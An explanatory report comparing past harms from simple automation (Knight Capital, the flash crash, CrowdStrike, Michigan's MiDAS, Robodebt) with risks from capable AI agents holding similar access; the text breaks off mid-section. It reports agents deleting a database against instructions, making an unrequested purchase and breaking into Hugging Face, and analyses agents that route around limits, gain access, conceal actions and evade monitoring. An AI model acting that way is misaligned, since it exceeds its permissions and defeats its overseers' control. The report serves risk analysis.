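# Do harms from simple automation predict the risks of capable AI agents with similar access?

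## What is being compared, and why does access matter?

Companies have long let computer programs act on important systems without a person approving each step. Programs route share orders to stock exchanges, delete old files, install updates, and open and close valves. They usually do this well, but occasionally one does a great deal of damage in minutes. Companies now give AI agents similar work, and often the same passwords and connections. These agents are systems built on large language models that can plan a task and carry it out over many steps. Writers on the risks of AI agents regularly cite the older accidents as evidence, but they draw opposite lessons.

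### Terms

Simple automation is a program that follows fixed rules and does not change its method when something blocks it. Examples include a thermostat and a script (a short list of commands) that deletes temporary files every night. A capable agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal, choosing its own means. A precedent is a past harm from simple automation that someone offers as evidence about AI agents.

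An old criterion in computer science separates the two kinds of system. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. The nightly script has no autonomy by that test, because its author decided in advance what it would do in every case. Other systems fall somewhere in between, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agents by four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's ability to act directly on its surroundings, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) ties it to the agent's access to outside tools and services.

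Efficacy comes largely from what people connect a system to, so this report separates access from capability. Access is the set of credentials (passwords and digital keys), permissions, tools and network connections a system has. Capability is how well a system can carry out difficult tasks, whatever its access.

Access and capability can vary independently, as an example with email shows. Suppose the owner of a mailbox sets up a rule that deletes every message older than a year. The rule can only compare dates and delete messages, but it has access to every message in the account. If the owner types "day" instead of "year", the rule will delete almost the whole archive overnight. Now suppose the same person opens a chatbot that has no connection to the mailbox. The chatbot can draft a letter of condolence or sort out a dispute over an invoice, but it can't delete any messages, even by mistake.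 If the owner then gives the chatbot the password, it gains access to the mailbox without becoming more capable.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, divides access into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources a system can technically use, such as the infrastructure for sending email, while permissions are the actions its developers authorise. A system may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish one. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots and other autonomous machines, similarly distinguishes capability from authority, since being able to administer medication does not give a machine the authority to do so in a clinic. Some kinds of access also allow a system to gain more. In Apollo's example, an AI system that can create cloud accounts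 and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

### The Knight Capital accident

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its programs cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

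The program, SMARS, was an order router. It received "parent" orders from elsewhere in Knight's systems and, as needed, split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was full, but this went unnoticed because Knight no longer used the function.

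In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new programme for retail investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No written procedure required a second person to check. The flag now started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

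The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, after some orders for early trading had passed through SMARS. An internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff, with messages that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

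When the market opened, 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg. For each one, the router rapidly sent child orders and, without the counter, kept sending them after the customer's order was full. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but it was not linked to SMARS. The SEC's press release, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013), reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders. The resulting trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than ten per cent.

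At the opening, senior staff saw a large position build up in an internal account but could not stop it. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could halt orders. The monitoring tool did not display limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged under heavy volume. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

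Many retellings still put Knight's loss at $440 million, the early figure reported in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012), which Fortune published the day after the accident. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press report *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the rival firm Getco, which helped to bail Knight out, later merged with it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the 2010 market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the markets.

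Several things the router did not do matter for any comparison with AI agents. It did not detect that 212 orders had turned into millions, because it had no check of outgoing orders against incoming ones. It ran the same instructions from the first minute to the last, and Knight's own staff caused the spread to seven more servers. It hid nothing, since the positions piled up in an account that managers were watching and the emails had pointed to the faulty function before the opening. It did not seek further access, but traded through its ordinary connection with Knight's capital already behind it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading schemes built on language models, classes the accident as a robustness failure with no attacker.

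### Three readings of the precedents

The reassuring argument has two premises.

1. Competent agents notice obvious errors, including those that simple automation repeats thousands of times.
2. People detected the harms of simple automation, and the damage stayed within bounds.

Capable agents with similar access should therefore do less harm than the older programs did.

*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, is the classic statement of the first premise. Pinker considers it self-refuting to imagine an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that would still wreak havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He considers the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals part of intelligence, rather than an add-on that engineers might forget to install. Pinker was writing about imagined superintelligent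 machines, and the first premise applies his argument to ordinary business software. A competent trader with an order for 1,000 shares stops at 1,000. An AI agent of similar competence should do the same, provided that it can see the completed trades coming back. SMARS partly lacked access to that information.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similarly reassuring conclusion, but they rely more on institutions than on the system's own judgment. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in lower-stakes settings before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions, and that one that takes commands too literally would fail in those settings. They expect AI capability to keep rising but want to limit power, "the ability to modify one's environment", partly through least privilege, the security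 principle of giving each user or program only the access its task requires. They consider deception by AI systems an important engineering problem, which developers can work on with the help of AI itself.

Apollo's playbook offers a rough measure for the second premise. It reserves "loss of control" for events that cause at least about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold it adapted from a US homeland security assessment. Lesser events that people can stop at little or no cost count as "Deviation". Apollo puts two agent incidents in this category. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Whether a harm looks bounded depends partly on who bears it. Knight's loss was also well below $1.4 billion, but it pushed the firm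 to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The critical argument can grant all of this about the older programs and deny that it carries over. Capable agents, it holds, add three things that those programs lacked:

- (a) adaptation: when a limit or an error blocks one route, the agent tries another;
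- (b) access acquisition: the agent gains credentials, permissions or connections that nobody granted for the task;
- (c) concealment: the agent acts or reports in a way that makes an action harder for people to notice.

The old record therefore understates the risk.

Each addition could have made the Knight accident worse. If Knight had tied its $2 million limit to order entry, the router would have stopped at the limit because it had no other way to continue, but an adaptive system might have looked for a second account. The router could spend only what its existing connection reached, whereas a system that acquired access could have spent more. Managers saw the positions growing from the opening, but they might have missed this if the software had reported that all was well. *AI Agent Security*, a post on a personal security blog, argues from the Knight accident that the potential for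 unintended consequences grows with an agent's ability to find new paths to its objective.

Part of the difficulty is that customers want agents that adapt, since an agent that gave up at the first error message would be of little use. Apollo regards present incidents as easy to contain, but expects that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more access or get around the limits on their own. Agents have already acquired access in at least one case, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

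A third position, the access view, sets aside the dispute over competence and treats the precedents as evidence of how much damage access alone allows, whoever or whatever holds it. A tired employee, a broken script and a clever agent with the same deletion rights can all empty the same database, as an agent did at the company PocketOS. The market access rule reflects much the same idea. Daniel Hawke, then head of the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, said in the press release that brokers must ask of each component what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The answers do not depend on how sophisticated the component is.

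*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) uses that rule as one of its criteria for assessing options-trading systems built on language models. It rates each system on its autonomy, the scope of the orders it can write and the worst loss it could reach. Kuang and Lin's system only recommends trades, which a person would have to place. It receives the lowest ratings for autonomy and order-writing and is rated as having no reachable loss, although a person who followed its advice could still lose money. The scale therefore ranks an excellent adviser with no connection to a broker below a crude program that has one.

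The same reasoning leads to remedies that restrict access. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of coding agents that can change and deploy software, and separates outages from irreversible acts such as deleting a live data store. The model's remedy for irreversible acts is to remove the destructive permission or restrict which agents hold it. Because the parameters are illustrative, the result describes the structure of the problem but doesn't measure its size. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) examines an AI system that handles classified documents, and finds that withdrawing two permissions would prevent it both from over-classifying information and from leaking it to someone without clearance.

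Few authors attribute risk to access alone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the risk of agent failures to the stakes of an action, its reversibility and the agent's affordances, but it counts memory and planning ability as affordances, and these are at least partly capabilities. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that automation carries the failure through to harm, and the size of the harm. For Knight, it uses a loss of $440 million, a factor of 0.9 for the degree of automation and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million to get a failure probability of about 0.98 per software deployment. That figure deserves little trust because it is based on a single accident that had already happened and a guessed maximum. Separating the factors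 is more useful, because a firm can lower the chance of failure without reducing the possible loss, or the reverse.

Given that separation, the access view differs from both arguments. The competence in premise 1 makes an error less likely but doesn't reduce the damage that the agent's credentials allow. The access view also assumes that access stays as people set it, which the critics deny in (b). If an agent can widen its own access, its initial permissions don't show the worst loss it could cause.

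## When does a record of past accidents tell us about a new kind of system?

A firm that has run a script for years knows roughly how often it went wrong and what the mistakes cost. Suppose the firm now hands the script's job and password to an AI agent. The old figures help predict the agent's mistakes only where those mistakes have the same causes as the script's.

### The four parts of expected harm

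Expected harm is the average loss over many repetitions of the same situation. Four quantities multiply to give it:

expected harm = number of consequential actions × chance that an action is damaging × chance that nothing stops the damage × loss if nothing does

An action is consequential if it could do damage when it is wrong, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

In an invented example, a script takes 10,000 consequential actions a year and makes one damaging error per 10,000 actions. Staff and safeguards stop 90% of the errors, and each one they miss costs $1 million. The agent that replaces the script makes errors one-tenth as often per action. The firm gives the agent five times as many actions because it is more useful. Staff and safeguards stop only 60% of its errors because they are harder to spot.

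| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions a year | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that an action is damaging | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that nothing stops the damage | 10% | 40% |
| Loss if nothing does | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss a year | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The agent makes half as many errors a year as the script, but its expected loss is twice as high. To bring the loss back to $100,000, the firm would have to stop 80% of the agent's errors.

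The rival arguments about the precedents concern different rows of this table. An agent's competence lowers the chance of an error, but adaptation and concealment raise the chance that nothing stops the error, and gaining access can raise the loss. The loss is the easiest figure to carry over from the script's record if the agent has the same access as the script and doesn't gain more.

The formula is exact only if the loss figure is the average for errors that nobody stopped. Suppose staff catch 90 small errors, which would have cost $10,000 each, and miss ten large ones, which cost $1 million each. The real loss is $10 million. An analyst who multiplied the ten missed errors by the average potential cost of all 100, which is $109,000, would predict a loss of about $1.1 million.

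Changes in one quantity can also affect another. The similar formula in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on how much a firm automates. The paper notes that this might not hold, because firms may test highly automated systems more thoroughly and systems that make more decisions meet more unusual cases. In the invented example, the firm gave the agent more actions because it was useful, so an estimate that changed only the error rate would have been five times too low, even before accounting for the weaker safeguards.

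### What makes an analogy strong

Estimating an agent's behaviour from a script's record is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of such arguments, in which a source and a target share some known features, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is simple automation and the target is the capable agent.

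Counting similarities is not enough to judge an argument from analogy, although John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some support. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" relates swans to each other in the same formal way that "is congruent with" relates line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that line segments of the same length do too, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans gather.

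Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The source and target must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the predicted feature in the source, and the target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causes. According to the encyclopedia, these requirements are too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways. He knew of no cause that linked those resemblances to the attraction. Critics also object that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

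Under Paul Bartha's more recent account, the source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the predicted one, and the target must have no critical difference that breaks that connection. Legal precedents work in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents before they reached her. Courts applied the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not apply it to a defective crane that injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Neither machine resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the workman's chance to examine the crane removed part of the reason for the original ruling.

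Under Bartha's conditions, Knight Capital supports one conclusion about AI agents but not another. It supports the conclusion that a fast system with broad access to the markets can nearly ruin a firm within an hour. Knight's loss depended on the router's speed, its access and a position limit that could not halt orders, and all of these would be the same for an agent in the router's place. Knight Capital does not show that staff would notice an agent's harm as quickly as they noticed the router's. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because the router did nothing to disguise its positions and an agent might.

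The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can settle such cases. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the target, which someone has to investigate and establish. The encyclopedia also distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea deserves investigation and using it to show that the idea is probable to some degree. A single famous accident can show that a risk deserves investigation, but it can't show how often similar accidents will happen.

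### Hazards that respond to defences

Attackers can adapt to defenses, unlike natural hazards such as earthquakes. A burglar who finds a locked door, for example, may try the window. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this difference undermines a method the US Department of Homeland Security borrowed from engineering, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. The method's defenders had claimed that estimating these probabilities was no different in principle from estimating them for a machine or a natural hazard.

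In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He uses the ranking to choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong.

Another of their examples shows how a good statistical record can mislead even when the attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis. The defender has records of about 2,100 past attacks of two types, A and B, and can improve its defences against only one type. The attackers also know which attacks their elite members carried out, but the defender doesn't.

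| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers (known to the defender) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type A looks four times as dangerous as type B only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. For both groups of attackers, B works about twice as often as A. If the defender strengthens its defences against A and this pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The record is then a poor guide because it reflects the attackers' past choices as well as the weaknesses of the defences, and those choices have changed.

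Brown and Cox advise defenders to hedge. In a third example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which saves 900,000 people if that target is attacked, or both targets lightly, which saves 800,000 whichever is attacked. Protecting both is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work and switches to A if it won't, even though the odds alone seem to favor protecting only B. Protecting both then saves 576,000 lives on average (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), while protecting only B saves 540,000 (0.6 × 900,000).

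A record of accidents with simple automation can mislead us about an AI agent even if the agent isn't hostile, as long as it keeps trying after it fails. Suppose ten routes lead to a customer database and a firm blocks nine of them. A faulty script that takes one route at random will now reach the database a tenth as often, but an agent that tries every route until one works will still reach it every time. A firm that relied on the script's record would conclude that blocking routes is very effective, which would be wrong for the agent.

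Responding to defences can also reduce harm. Brown and Cox point out that attackers may give up if they learn that their plans will fail, and that the analysis of machine failures has no equivalent to this deterrence. An agent may likewise stop when it reads a warning, but a script can't respond to one unless its author wrote a rule for doing so.

Ezell and Collins (2011) defended the probabilistic method in *Letter to the Editor*, and Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer their objections in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. Ezell and Collins also objected that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answer that a single counterexample is enough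 to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

The two sides also disagreed about how well anyone can forecast conflict. Ezell cited a US military forecasting system whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models based on recent events and a few fixed facts, such as population size, could come close to those scores. A model that relied only on recent events would miss every new outbreak of conflict and every ending. Any forecast for AI agents that simply extends the record of older programs has the same weakness and will look accurate until agents start to behave differently.

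Later work supports a position between the two. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied several techniques to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to assign probabilities directly to attackers' decisions, particularly because attackers adapt. Methods based on game theory helped by breaking that judgment into smaller ones. They still use probabilities, but they model the attacker's choices explicitly. The National Academies similarly concluded in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* that event trees, which map sequences of chance events, are not enough on their own to model terrorism.

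Developers of AI agents have an advantage over counterterrorism analysts because they can block an agent's route thousands of times and count how often it looks for another.

### Short records and rare disasters

Such tests are harder to interpret when the count is zero. If *n* independent trials produce no harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If each trial causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower still when *p* is higher.

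A thousand trials without harm therefore cannot rule out a harm rate of 0.3%. To show that the agent in the invented example errs no more than once in 100,000 actions, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without an error. The trials must also resemble real use. Knight's altered Power Peg code did no damage for seven years after 2005, but Knight wasn't using it, so those years contained no trials.

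The record is especially thin for the worst outcomes. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study "loss of control" inside an AI company. They define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They don't estimate its probability, because they put the historical rate of catastrophic cases at zero and consider current tests of how AI systems tend to behave too immature to fill the gap. If an event hasn't yet occurred, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its yearly rate at three divided by the number of years observed, so three years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate of one a year.

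Even a record with many accidents can mislead if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total. Suppose 999 accidents in every 1,000 cost $10,000 and the other one costs $100 million. The average cost is about $110,000. A firm with 50 accidents on record has a 95% chance of never having had the expensive kind (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). In that case, its recorded average would be $10,000, about one-eleventh of the true average. In some heavy-tailed distributions the theoretical average is infinite, so the recorded average never settles on a fixed value, however long the record grows.

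Neither a firm's own record nor a list of famous accidents gives a usable rate of disasters for an agent. The firm's record is short, so it will usually make disasters look too rare. The list makes them look too common, because writers cite Knight Capital for its enormous loss and leave out the trading programs that failed the same year and lost a few thousand dollars.

### When the organisation causes the harm

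Past accidents could still be useful without a rate if they identify causes that agents will share. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson looks for such causes in the surrounding organisation. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she criticises accident reports that trace a chain of events back to one mistake and stop there. One of her cases is the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. A worker left out a slip disk, which should have been in place while a pipe was washed. By then the company and its Indian subsidiary had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce. Leveson argues that something else would have triggered an accident even if the worker had fitted the disk. A similar leak had happened the year before, with less serious consequences.

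*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) divides the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level is the events that lead directly to the loss, which are usually unique to one accident. The middle level is the conditions behind those events, such as a software flaw or an operator who fails to notice a problem. The highest level is systemic causes, such as complacency, pressure to produce and poor control of changes, which recur throughout an organisation or industry.

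At Knight, the lowest level was the flood of orders. The middle level included the old code and the server the technician missed. The highest level included the lack of a second check on installations, the limit that could not halt orders, and the warning emails that nobody acted on. If Knight had replaced the router with an AI agent, the events and software flaws would have been different, but the systemic causes would have remained. On this view, the accident is evidence about any system Knight might have installed in the same place.

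One weakness of this view is that investigators look for complacency and production pressure after an accident. Many organisations with the same faults may never have an accident, and accident reports can't show how many. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons of her methods with older ones are only beginning.

Carlucci and colleagues tested how far systems-safety methods carry over to AI. They modelled a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally, drawing on public documents from developers. They found several weaknesses that do not depend on the agent being faulty:

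- The published rules named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it.
- Staff might stop an agent too late, because the decision procedure takes time or a warning is waiting in a queue.
- Monitoring software examines an agent's work after a session ends, so its warning may arrive after a reviewer has already accepted the code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and may end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

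The delayed warnings closely resemble Knight's unread emails. But the researchers had no operational data and did not confirm that any of these hazards occurs at a real company.

They also identify a limit to the approach. One of their three methods, which examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm, assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that changed its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. Precedents about weak organisations therefore apply to agents, but may understate the problem if the agent works around the organisation's controls.

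### Earlier forecasts

Several researchers used older accidents to forecast the harms of more advanced systems. In a 2016 report on autonomous weapons for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre argued that complex weapons would eventually fail in ways their operators had not foreseen. A faulty weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until someone intervened or it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same design might fail at the same time. As in the access view, Scharre measured danger by the damage a system can do before people regain control. He described how such failures could happen but not when or how often, so a few years without one would not prove him wrong.

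In 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a timeline of past AI failures to predict that failures would become steadily more frequent and more serious as AI systems became more capable. He developed the argument in a 2019 paper. The deleted database at PocketOS and the break-in at Hugging Face fit the direction of his forecast, but they don't show that capability is the cause. Accidents can become more frequent because people use more AI systems, even if each action becomes safer. Yampolskiy also warned that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be an irreversible catastrophe, but no event has yet tested that claim.

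Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology predicted in 2021 that AI accidents would become more damaging as machine learning spread to more important work. They distinguished failures of robustness, in which unfamiliar inputs make a system malfunction; failures of specification, in which it pursues something other than what its designers intended; and failures of assurance, in which people can't adequately monitor or control it. These categories still describe many agent incidents, such as the Operator agent's unrequested purchase, which looks like a failure of specification. But Arnold and Toner were mainly concerned with systems that malfunction in the role people have given them, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face went outside their role.

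## Were the harms of simple automation detected and bounded?

The second premise of the reassuring argument is that people detected the harms of simple automation and the damage stayed limited. Knight Capital fits this premise fairly well, but it mostly lost its own money, on a public market where large mistakes are hard to hide. Other automated systems have harmed people who had no say in running them, and some did so for years.

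Time to detection is the time between a harmful action and when someone responsible learns of it. Early detection helps only if that person then acts. In three of the six cases below, the people harmed complained early, but those in charge kept defending the system. When the harm stopped therefore matters as much as when somebody noticed it.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The main official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. Mother Jones (2010) quotes its central passage. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program's only rule was to sell at a rate of 9% of the trading volume over the previous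 minute, "without regard to price or time".

Under this rule, if the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next, and if it traded 50,000, about 4,500. This works well when heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. But in a panic, trading is heavy because so many people are trying to sell, so the rule adds the most selling when the market can least absorb it. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program fed its orders to the market within 20 minutes. It needed no special access, since any large investor could have placed the same order.

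An automatic safeguard at the exchange ended the fall in futures prices. About 13 minutes after the program started, the E-Mini price dropped by 12.75 points in roughly half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5 points, according to testimony by CME Group, which runs the exchange. This triggered a rule that paused trading for five seconds. In a statement on the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The price then rose by more than 40 points. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also credited the pause.

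The safeguard reacted to the price and the gap, whatever their cause, and did not identify the selling program or switch it off. Regulators published their findings on the cause on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, and those findings were incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with software that placed large orders he meant to cancel. He had disguised his intentions, and the authorities took nearly five years to charge him.

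Much of the damage was reversible. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, including some at a penny a share. Investors who had sold at low but less extreme prices had to accept their losses.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. From there it can observe every program on a machine and block malicious ones before they do damage. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary application usually closes only that application.

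At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file of new detection rules "as part of regular operations" (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review*, 2024). One of the rules made Falcon check the 21st item in a list that had only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody had caught the mismatch, which dated from a February software release. In tests and in the first live rules, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing item. An automated checker approved the July file because the checker, too, was designed for 21 items. CrowdStrike also released the file without first sending it to a small group of machines, as it now does.

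CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals 'root cause' of global Microsoft meltdown* reported that the outage took television stations off the air, disrupted airline schedules and led hospitals to cancel appointments.

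CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024) told customers that withdrawing the file protected machines that came online afterwards. The withdrawal did not revive machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of action on 24 July may have been well above 3%.

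CrowdStrike learned of the fault quickly because the crashes were obvious. If the faulty file had instead stopped Falcon from recognising one kind of attack, it could have passed the same weak checks and reached the same machines, but they would have kept running. Customers might then have learned of the fault only when an attacker got in.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) determined whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The state paid $47 million for it and began using it in 2013. It ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under a freedom of information law indicated that a data-import fault often caused MiDAS to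 issue fraud findings without all the information it needed.

The 93% error rate in that headline comes from a partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that the state had re-examined some of them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%).

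The state's full review produced lower but still very high rates. It covered 62,784 unappealed findings, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

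Investigators may have improved the results, but the agency may also have sent them a different mix of cases. Either way, the 44% error rate shows that a human check can give little protection when it starts from a computer's accusation.

The agency said, however, that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly attributed it to fraud. A fraud finding carried a penalty, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

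By April 2016, the television station FOX 17 had been reporting on such cases for a year. In autumn 2015, about two years after MiDAS began issuing findings, the agency said employees would start to double-check them. It finished its review in August 2017 and by then was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights under review, and compared this average with the income the person had reported when claiming. If the average was higher, the government could demand money back.

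The method fails for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office would record A$13,000 for the year. The system would average that to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, and so calculate A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits.

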